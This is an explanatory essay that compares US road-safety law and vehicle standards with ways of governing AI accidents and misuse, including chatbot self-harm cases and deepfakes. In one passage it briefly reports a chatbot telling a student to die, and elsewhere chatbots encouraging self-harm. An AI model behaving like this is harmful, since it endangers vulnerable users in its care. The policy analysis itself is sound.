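# Road safety and drink-driving law as a model for governing AI accidents and misuse

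## What is being compared, and why compare road safety with AI?

Road safety policy consists of the vehicle standards, traffic laws, police practices and court rules that governments use to reduce deaths and injuries on the road. Some researchers and advocates now look to its history for guidance on governing artificial intelligence (AI). The comparison matters most for AI systems that harm individual people. Some of these harms are accidents, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm or a driverless car crashes. Others come from misuse, as when someone uses AI to commit fraud or make a sexual deepfake (a fabricated image or video of a real person).

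An estimated 36,640 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. These figures are from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle standards and orders recalls. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives a rate of 21.02 for 1923. That early figure is rough, and the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 for the same year. On either figure, the rate has fallen by more than 90%.

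### Deaths and death rates

The number of deaths, however, was about twice as high in 2025 as in 1923, because Americans drove some 39 times as far. Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts harm, here miles driven, and the number of deaths is the death rate multiplied by exposure. The figures below are FHWA's, with NHTSA's estimate for 2025.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
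|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 3,262 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 2,904 | 1.34 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

Slightly more people died on US roads in 1937 than in 2025, with less than a tenth of the driving. Between 1966 and 1972, deaths rose by 9% while deaths per 100 million miles driven fell by 20%. Someone could have called the new federal vehicle standards a failure based on the count or a success based on the rate, but neither conclusion would have been well founded, because the rate had already fallen from 21.02 to 5.50 before Congress passed the first federal vehicle-safety law in 1966. A falling rate shows that a mile of driving became safer, but not which measure, if any, made it safer.

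In 2020, road deaths rose by 7% even though driving fell by 11% during the pandemic, so more driving cannot explain the increase.

The size of a trend also depends on the denominator. The National Safety Council, which counts deaths by somewhat different criteria from NHTSA, found that between 2015 and 2024 deaths rose 13%, deaths per mile rose 7% and deaths per registered vehicle rose only 1%. An overall figure can also hide a rise in deaths within one group. Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026) reported that cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, while total deaths fell by 6.7%.

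Most of the recent fall in the death rate has reversed an earlier rise. The rate went from 1.08 in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an estimated 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That rate is best compared with the 1.05 of the first half of 2025, not the full-year 1.10, because the second half of the year has had more deaths per mile than the first in every year since 2014.

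### Kinds of measure and kinds of harm

Governments and courts have used three kinds of measure on the road, and each has a counterpart in AI. A technical fix is a change to the product that prevents harm or makes it less severe. Examples are seat belts and the safeguards that the social media company Snap added to its chatbot, My AI, in 2023. Enforcement means detecting and penalising people or firms that break a rule. Police breath-test a driver and a court takes away their licence; Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine an online service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and a civil court usually decides whether it applies. A driver who injures a pedestrian may have to pay for the pedestrian's treatment, and Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy suit in Illinois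 over face recognition.

These AI examples appear in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI incidents with what the companies involved had told their investors. They also show that one case can involve more than one of the three kinds. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the settlement, so the product change followed a liability case. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute several such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

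The other distinction is between accident and misuse. An AI accident is harm that neither the user nor the maker intended. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. AI misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose, such as by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. On the road, a tyre bursting at speed is comparable to an AI accident, and drunk driving is the usual analogy for misuse.

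The drunk driver is an imperfect comparison for someone who misuses AI, though. Someone who drives home drunk knowingly breaks the law but seldom wants to hit anyone, whereas a deepfake scammer harms the victim deliberately to get their money. A penalty that deters the driver may do little to deter the scammer, who stands to profit and may live in another country.

Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from three public databases, 43% involved malicious actors or misuse and 13% involved failures of AI system safety. The second category is narrower than "accident", since a person's unsafe reliance on a chatbot is classified separately. The databases depend on press coverage, which favours large firms and English-speaking countries. The counts are also not adjusted for how much AI is used, so they don't measure how risky any given use is.

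Road law deals mainly with a maker and a driver, while AI usually involves three parties. A developer builds the model, a deployer offers it in a product, and a user talks to it or gives it work. The developer can change the model without telling the deployer, even after the product is on sale. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents in the study, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the system. In those cases, a regulator has no provider or deployer to fine, and a victim can sue only the perpetrator.

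### Haddon's matrix

William Haddon Jr., a physician and engineer who became the first head of NHTSA, developed the standard way to describe where a safety measure can act. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper from the late 1960s, he objected to the view that road safety was only a matter of preventing crashes. He began with Hugh De Haven, a First World War pilot who had survived a serious crash and wanted to know why others had died in milder ones. In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. He concluded, and later laboratory work confirmed, that the human body can survive very large impacts if something spreads and cushions the force.

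Haddon therefore split the problem into phases. Before the crash, drunk driving, burst tyres and bad road design make a collision more likely. During it, door locks, steering columns and belts determine whether anyone is injured and how badly. Afterwards, the outcome depends on the ambulance and the hospital. To support this, he calculated that at the injury rates of the time, at least one car in five would eventually be in a crash that injured somebody inside it, so a maker could hardly treat such a crash as outside the normal use of the product.

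The matrix crosses these phases with what one might change: the person, the vehicle, and the physical and social surroundings. A version in *A life course approach to injury prevention* puts driver skill, good brakes and speed limits in the first row; seat-belt use, airbags and median barriers in the second; and first-aid knowledge, protection against fire and emergency services in the third. Here is a small version for a chatbot that talks with a suicidal user.

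| | Person | Chatbot | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The user's state of mind, age and isolation | Training and testing against replies that encourage self-harm | Access to mental health care; laws on companion chatbots |
| During | Whether the user mentions a plan, or tells anyone else | Recognising danger, withholding information about methods, offering a crisis line | A crisis line that answers; a friend nearby; no lethal means within reach |
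| After | Treatment and support for the user, or for the family | Human review of the conversation and correction of the model | Emergency care; incident reports; lawsuits, which families have begun to bring |

California's SB 243 already fits in the top right cell. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that the law regulates companion chatbots and includes disclosure and safety protocols for conversations with minors. Haddon's arithmetic also applies to AI, at least loosely. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will talk with some who are suicidal, and its makers can know this before they release it.

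Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A crash lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a conversation can go on for weeks, so the middle row has room for measures that no car could take. But the product would have to detect that the user is getting worse when it may itself be the cause, a conflict that doesn't arise with a seat belt. The harm is also harder to predict. Mechanical energy injures people in a crash, and SafetyLit, an injury-research service, points out that engineers can use physics and anatomy to predict how much damage a given amount of it will do. No comparable law relates a sentence on a screen to the harm it does to a reader.

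The matrix has at least proved usable outside road safety. Queensland Health's *Haddon's matrix* applies it to falls among older people, and *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies it to terrorist bombings of subways, so it can be used for deliberate harm as well as accidents. However, it is only a list of places to look. It does not rank the cells, and an entry in a cell is not evidence that the measure works.

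### Who draws the comparison, and what they claim

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent argument for the comparison in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. Carmakers of Nader's day often spoke of the three E's of engineering, education and enforcement, but by engineering they meant the design of roads, so the list left out the design of cars. Kroll and colleagues credit Nader with bringing the vehicle back into the discussion as one part of a larger problem, and they think the AI industry needs the same correction.

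Kroll and colleagues mainly argue that safety is a property of whole systems rather than of components. They use "system" to mean the model, the filters around it, the people who use it, the managers who decide when to release it and the incentives those managers face. The system can hurt someone even when every component meets its specification, because harm can come from how the parts interact. On this view, a good benchmark score is evidence about a component. They also object to putting the blame on whoever was closest to the error, such as a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's wrong drug recommendation. Their remedies are largely organisational: safety staff with the power to delay a launch, records that let investigators trace a decision, and outside regulation where safety conflicts with a firm's interests.

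Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, give the user a larger role. They liken filters and similar safeguards to seat belts and airbags, but argue that cars became truly safe only once society also insisted on trained drivers. Their AI equivalent of "Don't drink and drive" is "Don't blindly trust AI". They offer no figures for the effect of driver training, and education was one of the three E's that Nader's generation of critics distrusted.

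Whether safety regulation holds a technology back is a separate dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that it need not, using the example of seat belts, which saved lives without making cars unaffordable or less useful for transport. The report concedes that AI changes many times faster than cars did, that computing crosses borders more easily, and that people can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. This last difference applies to some injuries to individuals more than others, since a chatbot user can close the program but the victim of a deepfake never chose to use one.

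*What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an essay by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, draws its lesson from a later episode. In 2017 Congress considered two bills that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety advocates, unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected, and both bills failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths. But they argue that driverless cars are far safer than human drivers and would have saved many lives if they had spread sooner, though they don't estimate how many.

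From this they conclude that rules should be based on measured results rather than feared ones, and that delay harms people whom nobody counts. They apply the argument to the more than 1,500 AI proposals then pending across the United States, and want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models.

Kroll and colleagues, like Frazier and Thierer, want evidence from real use, but the two groups disagree about what to conclude when there is none. A chatbot in its first month, for example, has no record of injuries. Frazier and Thierer consider fear unsupported by results a poor reason to hold the product back. Kroll and colleagues think a month without an injury proves very little, although an injury would prove that the system is unsafe.

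## How much did vehicle standards reduce deaths?

### The 1966 Act

Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. According to ABC 17 News, it also criticised the federal government for standards so lax that only a perfect driver could avoid an accident. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader's personal life, and the company's president apologised to him at a Senate hearing after this came out in early 1966. The scandal gave Nader, then a little-known lawyer, a national audience. Later that year, Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.

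*From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) explains the thinking behind the Act. Its supporters assumed that safety did not sell cars and that drivers would not change their behavior. The government would have to make carmakers develop protection they would not otherwise develop, an approach known as technology forcing. Congress told the new agency, the forerunner of NHTSA, to put safety ahead of cost. It added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought.

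### How standards and recalls work

A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard is a binding performance rule. It usually sets a test and the result a vehicle must achieve, and leaves the design to the maker. The original side-impact standard, for example, specified a crush test for doors, and makers passed it by putting steel beams inside the doors. Under the Act, a standard must be practicable, be stated in objective terms, and protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, injury and death.

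The maker certifies that its vehicles meet the standards. It can sell a new model without NHTSA's approval, whereas European authorities must approve a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA buys some vehicles once they are on sale and has them tested, and a failure can lead to a recall and a fine. This lets makers bring out new models quickly, but a car that breaks the rules may be on the road for months before the government finds out.

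A car can also meet every standard and still have a defect. NHTSA looks for defects in complaints from drivers and reports from carmakers, opens an investigation if it sees a pattern, and can order a recall. The carmaker must then tell the owners and, since 1974, has also had to repair the cars free of charge.

In the 1970s the courts made recalls fairly easy to order. NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to explain the failures or find anyone they had injured. Even overloading by the owner did not excuse the maker if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it. The idea of foreseeable misuse, which a maker could have expected and may have to design for, carries over to AI. The maker of an image generator can expect some users to ask for sexual images of real people, although they do so deliberately, while an owner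 who overloads a car is usually just careless.

### Kahane's estimate

The most detailed estimate is by NHTSA statistician Kahane (2015), who calculated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* that safety equipment in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The number saved each year rose from 115 to 27,621 over that period. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the total, energy-absorbing steering columns for 79,989 and frontal airbags for 42,856.

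Researchers cannot count prevented deaths directly, so Kahane combined a federal census of fatal crashes since 1975 with 82 NHTSA studies of individual technologies. A typical study compares cars of the same model built just before and just after the maker added a device, which keeps most other differences small. For seat belts, researchers can also compare two people in the same crash. If belts work, belted drivers should die less often relative to their front-seat passengers than unbelted drivers do.

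Kahane explains the method with an example. Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers of cars with 1960 technology die in frontal collisions with other vehicles. Energy-absorbing steering columns, which cushion the driver's impact with the wheel, reduce deaths in such crashes by 12.1%, so 879 would still have died with them. Three-point belts prevent 42% of those deaths, leaving 510. Frontal airbags prevent 25.3% of the remaining deaths, leaving 381. Together the three devices save 619 drivers, or 62%. Adding the percentages would give 79%, which is too high because it counts some drivers as saved more than once.

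Kahane had to work backwards from the deaths that occurred, because the census contains only people who died. Suppose it shows that 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in 1999 models, all with airbags and energy-absorbing columns. Airbags prevent 25.3% of deaths, so without them 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510, drivers would have died. Removing the belts as well raises the number to 510 ÷ 0.58, or 879, and removing the columns raises it to 879 ÷ 0.879, or 1,000. Kahane did this for each type of crash and each year, always removing the newest technology first.

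The order in which the devices are counted changes how much credit each one gets, but not the total. If the same percentages held in any order, counting airbags first, then columns, then belts would credit airbags with 253 of the 619 lives instead of 129, and belts with 276 instead of 369. For the same reason, Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure is 12,174. The official figure is how many more people would have died if nobody had worn a belt but cars had kept all their other equipment.

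The estimate leaves out better roads, better medical care, the decline in drink-driving, motorcycle helmets, shifts between large and small vehicles, and all nonfatal injuries. It counts a device only if NHTSA's studies found a statistically significant effect on deaths, and some promising devices failed that test. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) gives antilock brakes as an example.

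In a shorter conference version of the study, Kahane calls the central inference "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the people a belt saved. He also points out that if deaths had climbed towards 61,000 a year without safety equipment, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed at home on weekend nights. Those responses would have prevented some of the 613,501 deaths, so the real number of additional deaths would probably have been lower.

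### When the gains came

Kahane's figures for people inside cars and light trucks show how slowly the equipment took effect.

| Year | Actual deaths | Estimated deaths without the equipment | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 28,183 | 28,298 | 0.4% |
| 1966 | 39,130 | 39,465 | 0.8% |
| 1975 | 31,361 | 34,355 | 8.7% |
| 1984 | 30,177 | 34,935 | 13.6% |
| 1988 | 34,245 | 45,461 | 24.7% |
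| 2000 | 32,241 | 54,465 | 40.8% |
| 2012 | 21,696 | 49,214 | 55.9% |

The first federal standards took effect in 1968, but they applied only to new vehicles, and many older ones were still on the road in the mid-1970s. The only abrupt improvement came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws got millions of people to wear the belts already in their cars.

Deaths per mile fell by 20% between 1966 and 1972, as the first standards arrived, but the new equipment can explain only about a fifth of that fall. The share of deaths prevented by equipment rose from 0.8% to 5.2% over the same years. Kahane attributes the other improvements of that period to factors such as new interstate highways, the growth of cities and more driving by women, who have fewer fatal crashes.

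From 1960 to 2012, occupant deaths per mile fell by 81%. Kahane estimates that vehicle equipment cut the risk by 56% and everything else cut it by 57%. The two effects multiply, leaving 19% of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43 ≈ 0.19).

Mashaw and Harfst give the safety technologies less credit, based on the same research. They estimate that nearly three-quarters of the fall in the death rate since 1966 would have happened without them. Their method is to divide the fall that would have occurred anyway by the actual fall. Applied to Kahane's figures since 1960, it gives 57 points out of 81, or 70%. But if only the vehicles had improved, the rate would still have fallen by 56 points, or 69% of the actual fall. The two percentages overlap, so neither is a fair share of the credit. The safest reading is that vehicles and everything else mattered about equally.

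### How much of this was due to the law?

Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved counts the effect of safety equipment whether or not a rule required it. It includes devices that makers installed before a standard took effect, and improvements that no standard demanded, such as pretensioners, which tighten a belt at the start of a crash. This makes sense for measuring how much safer vehicles became, since an airbag protects a driver equally well whatever the maker's reason for fitting it, but it is not an estimate of how many lives regulation saved.

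Mashaw and Harfst think regulation achieved much less. They examined an earlier version of the study, which covered the years to 2002 and linked 18 life-saving technologies in passenger cars to federal standards. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard took effect, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars. Yet the study attributed only 44,483 of the 328,551 lives saved to voluntary improvements. Once a standard was in force, the study credited it with later installations, including those that carmakers would have made anyway. Nine of the 14 technologies were linked to the first standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing standards.

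Even when half of new cars already had a safety device, a standard could still extend it to the rest. One aim of the 1966 Act was to protect people who could not afford the better-equipped models. It is unknown how quickly the remaining cars would have gained the device without a rule. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that competition and the fear of lawsuits would have achieved much of the same result, but acknowledge that they have no data to show it.

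In NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) attribute 63% of the benefits of safety equipment from 1968 to 2019 to federal requirements and 37% to voluntary action. They estimate the total cost at about $1 trillion and the total benefit at $17.3 trillion, in 2019 dollars. Most of that benefit is the value they place on lives and health. The benefit from avoiding economic losses alone, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, is $3.7 trillion, still well above the cost.

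NHTSA is less careful in its publicity. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths by 2019 and with the full $17.3 trillion in benefits, although Simons and colleagues attribute $6.4 trillion of that to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. The same problem will arise with AI. If most chatbots already offer a crisis line when a law starts to require one, a later fall in harm will be weak evidence that the law worked.

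### From standards to recalls

NHTSA shifted away from the rulemaking that Congress had designed it to do and towards recalls. It and its predecessors issued an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976, and 19 a year over the next decade. Recalls grew from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the courts, Congress and the White House pushed the agency in this direction.

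Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but such evidence barely existed for equipment that hardly anyone had installed yet. One of the defeats concerned passive protection, such as airbags, which works without any action by the occupant. A rule requiring an untried safeguard in chatbots could face the same difficulty.

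By contrast, NHTSA won most of its recall cases in the same period. In 1974 Congress also favoured recalls over standards. Drivers were furious about new cars that would not start until they had buckled up, so Congress barred NHTSA from requiring this feature and gave itself a veto over some future rules. The same law raised the fines in recall cases and gave NHTSA new powers to inspect factories and demand documents. From the mid-1970s the White House also required increasingly strict cost-benefit reviews of standards, but not of recalls. Inside NHTSA, lawyers and economists gained influence over safety engineers, and the head of the rulemaking office ended up at a remote research centre in Ohio.

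Mashaw and Harfst call the years from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. NHTSA began issuing standards again after that, mostly because Congress demanded them, but they tended to require what carmakers were already doing. For example, buyers could get a built-in rear-view camera on only 5% of cars in 2005. By the time NHTSA issued its camera rule in 2014, after years of delay, cameras were standard or optional on 85%. The agency also came to rely on safety ratings, guidelines and voluntary agreements, which companies had little reason to fight in court.

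Recalls are a poor substitute for standards if few crashes result from defects. Mashaw and Harfst cite a federal survey that attributed 130 of 5,471 crashes (2.4%) to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved worn tyres or bad maintenance. A standard can also protect people in the other 97.6%, because a belt or an airbag works whatever caused the crash. Mashaw and Harfst also cite a statistical study by Bae and Benitez-Silva, which suggests that recalling a model reduces its accidents by about 10%. That would be surprisingly large, given how seldom vehicle faults cause crashes.

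Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes the whole account. In testimony to Congress in 2013, he said that NHTSA had continued to issue a substantial number of rules and that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of their effect. By their figures, the standard on belts and airbags and six others that date from before 1974 accounted for about 90% of the lives that federal standards saved in 2012.

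That last figure somewhat understates the value of newer standards, which had not had time to reach most vehicles. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road in 2012, yet Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 lives that year. But carmakers had begun to install it well before NHTSA required it, which is consistent with the view that the agency spreads existing technology rather than forcing carmakers to develop new technology.

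### People outside the car

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists accounted for only 2,935 of the 613,501 lives saved in Kahane's estimate, or less than half of 1%. Better brakes and stability control kept cars and light trucks from hitting them. Almost everything else on Kahane's list protects people inside a vehicle.

Gregory Shill, a law professor, argues in *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis* that larger vehicles have played a key part in the rise in pedestrian deaths, which he blames on the way American regulation developed. Carmakers earn more on larger vehicles and buyers like the comfort, while pedestrians bear the extra danger. Telling buyers about the risk would not solve this, because the risk is to other people. Shill compares the problem to pollution. People who appear in sexual deepfakes are in a similar position, since they are not the software maker's customers and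 it has no commercial reason to please them.

The Regulatory Review's *Solving the Pedestrian Safety Crisis* (2023) summarises the argument that NHTSA inherited its focus on occupants from the 1960s safety movement, which was mainly concerned with drivers, and from a regulatory tradition that encouraged car travel. The law's wording did not require this narrow focus. Streetsblog USA's *Four Ways Automotive Regulators Could Save Pedestrian Lives* (2023) reports Shill's point that the 1966 Act refers to protecting "the public", which includes pedestrians.

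The European Union adopted pedestrian-protection rules for new vehicles in 2009. According to The Regulatory Review, pedestrian deaths there fell by 19% between 2010 and 2018, while those in the United States rose. The comparison suggests the rules may have helped, but it can't isolate their effect, because Europe also differs in its streets, speed limits and car sizes. New rules also take years to reach most vehicles on the road, as Kahane's figures show.

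The United States long left pedestrian protection to carmakers. Streetsblog USA's *Vehicle Safety Standards Don't Protect Pedestrians* (2020) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, saw the slow spread of pedestrian-detection systems as one reason for the death toll. NHTSA did not propose its first rule on the exterior design of large trucks and SUVs to protect pedestrians until 2024, WBUR (2024) reported.

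### The delay to automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. It can protect people outside the car as well as those in it. It also shows how much a voluntary agreement can differ from a standard.

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put automatic braking in at least 95% of their new cars and light trucks. NHTSA negotiated the agreement with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that the companies had met the agreement's last target. However, the agreement required only modest braking performance. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better.

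The federal standard NHTSA issued in 2024 is far stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Large carmakers were to comply by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving them until September 2031 and moving the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives NHTSA's reasons for the extension. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on false positives, where a system wrongly detects danger in a safe situation. A car that brakes hard for no reason may cause the kind of crash the system should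 prevent, and drivers may stop trusting the system.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay to the automatic emergency braking rule unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, points out that the original deadline gave carmakers more than five years from 2024 to comply, and that about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. It finds the delay hard to understand when the government is speeding up approval of driverless vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year.

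The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes systems that would fall far short of the 2024 standard. NHTSA's test results are not conclusive either, because a rule meant to make companies improve a technology will usually demand more than their current products can do, and the tested cars were four model years ahead of the deadline. Evidence that stricter systems brake wrongly often enough to be dangerous would be a better argument for waiting, and NHTSA is still collecting it. If the proposal goes through, the loss in safety will continue after 2031, because cars sold without the stricter systems will remain on the road for many years.

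## Why did seat belts need a law about wearing them?

Kahane estimates that seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved by vehicle safety equipment, but for years they achieved little because few people wore them. The United States has required belts in new cars since 1968, yet in the early 1980s only 14% of Americans wore one regularly, according to *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020).

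Surveys that Justice White (1983) cited in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, a Supreme Court decision on car safety, suggest that most people who didn't wear seat belts were not refusing on principle. Between 20% and 40% of the public opposed wearing belts. A larger group forgot them or found them a nuisance, and 40% to 50% of people wore one at least some of the time. The government first tried to solve the problem by changing cars, and states only later started to fine drivers.

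### The ignition interlock

In 1972 NHTSA required cars built after August 1975 to protect people in the front seats automatically. For the two years before that, carmakers could instead install belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. (Alcohol interlocks apply the same idea to drunk drivers.) Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models.

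Jerry Mashaw, whose research with Harfst traced NHTSA's retreat from rulemaking, told Roos that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor. The 1974 law that banned interlock requirements also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds.

### Airbags, automatic belts and the Supreme Court

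That left passive protection, either an airbag that inflates when a sensor detects a crash or an automatic belt that is attached to the door and wraps around the occupant when the door closes. By White's count, the government issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject, in which it twice imposed the requirement and then dropped it.

These reversals were rarely due to the technology. In 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, found that passive protection was workable and affordable, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive protection in all new cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA estimated that the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the Reagan administration reopened the question, citing the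 car industry's economic troubles, and NHTSA withdrew the rule before it took effect.

NHTSA still thought airbags worked, but carmakers had changed their plans. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA said it could not count on belt use rising by even five percentage points, and the rule would cost about $1 billion.

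The insurer State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. If automatic belts were likely to fail, the obvious response was to require airbags, but NHTSA had not discussed an airbags-only rule at all. All nine justices agreed that it should have discussed one and explained why it rejected automatic belts that owners could not unhook. The Court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought NHTSA's doubts about detachable belts were reasonable and added that a newly elected administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

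The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, although AAA Northeast's *A Seat Belt History Timeline* (2026) incorrectly reports that it ordered the government to reinstate the requirement. NHTSA could still have dropped the rule if it had given good enough reasons. Instead, the government adopted a new rule, which a U.S. Department of Justice brief describes as requiring passive protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in from September 1986.

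According to Roos, Elizabeth Dole, by then transportation secretary, offered in the new rule to drop the requirement for passive protection if two-thirds of the states passed laws requiring people to wear belts by April 1989. Cars already had belts, so a wearing law would cost the manufacturers almost nothing. Senior executives of General Motors and Chrysler lobbied state legislators in person. But at least eight states refused to pass a law, and some of the others set fines below the $25 minimum in Dole's rule. The requirement therefore stayed, and Americans got both wearing laws and passive protection.

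Airbags then replaced automatic belts, although the rule allowed either. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) attributes this to buyers, who believed airbags were safer. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, but he gives the market much of the credit.

### Protection that does not depend on the user

The justices disagreed about how inertia would affect the use of detachable automatic belts. An ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip, while an automatic belt protects people on every trip until someone unhooks it, and does so again once someone reattaches it. White argued that the inertia that kept people from using ordinary belts would keep them using automatic ones. NHTSA had some evidence on this from cars already on the road.

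| Car | Ignition interlock with the automatic belts? | Use of ordinary belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, sold 1975–80 | Yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | Yes | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | No | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA objected that the interlocks had inflated the figures for belt use and that the buyers were not typical. General Motors had removed the interlock from the 1980 Chevettes and belt use hardly changed, which weakens the first objection. The second is harder to answer, because people who choose a car with automatic belts may be more willing than most to wear belts, and nobody knew how many reluctant drivers would unhook them.

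AI safeguards differ in the same way. A parental control that a parent has to find and switch on is like an ordinary belt, and a filter that is on until the user disables it is like a detachable automatic one. The figures above are a reason to prefer the filter, at least for preventing accidents. They are weak evidence about misuse, because a driver who leaves a belt hooked up loses only a little comfort, while someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake has a strong motive to disable the filter.

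### New York and the first eight states

Australia began requiring people to wear seat belts in the early 1970s, and many European countries and Canadian provinces followed. New York's law, the first in the United States, took effect in December 1984 with a $50 fine. Some people fiercely opposed such laws. The Michigan legislator who proposed one in the early 1980s received hate mail comparing him to Hitler.

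Roadside surveys found that belt use in New York rose from 16% in October 1984 to 57% the following April, then slipped to 46% by September. Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, report a similar jump and partial relapse in many places. They also measured how deaths changed in the first eight American states with belt laws, using monthly figures from January 1976 to June 1986.

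Monthly deaths in one state vary a great deal by chance, so the researchers aligned the data from the eight states with laws by the month each law began and added them together. They then compared the death rate per mile with that of eight neighbouring states without a law. Relative to those neighbours, front-seat deaths fell by 8.7%. Deaths in rear seats, which the laws did not cover, did not change, so safer roads or better hospitals are unlikely to explain the fall. The results for single states are much less reliable. New York's front-seat death rate fell by 12.4%, but by only 7.1% relative to Pennsylvania's.

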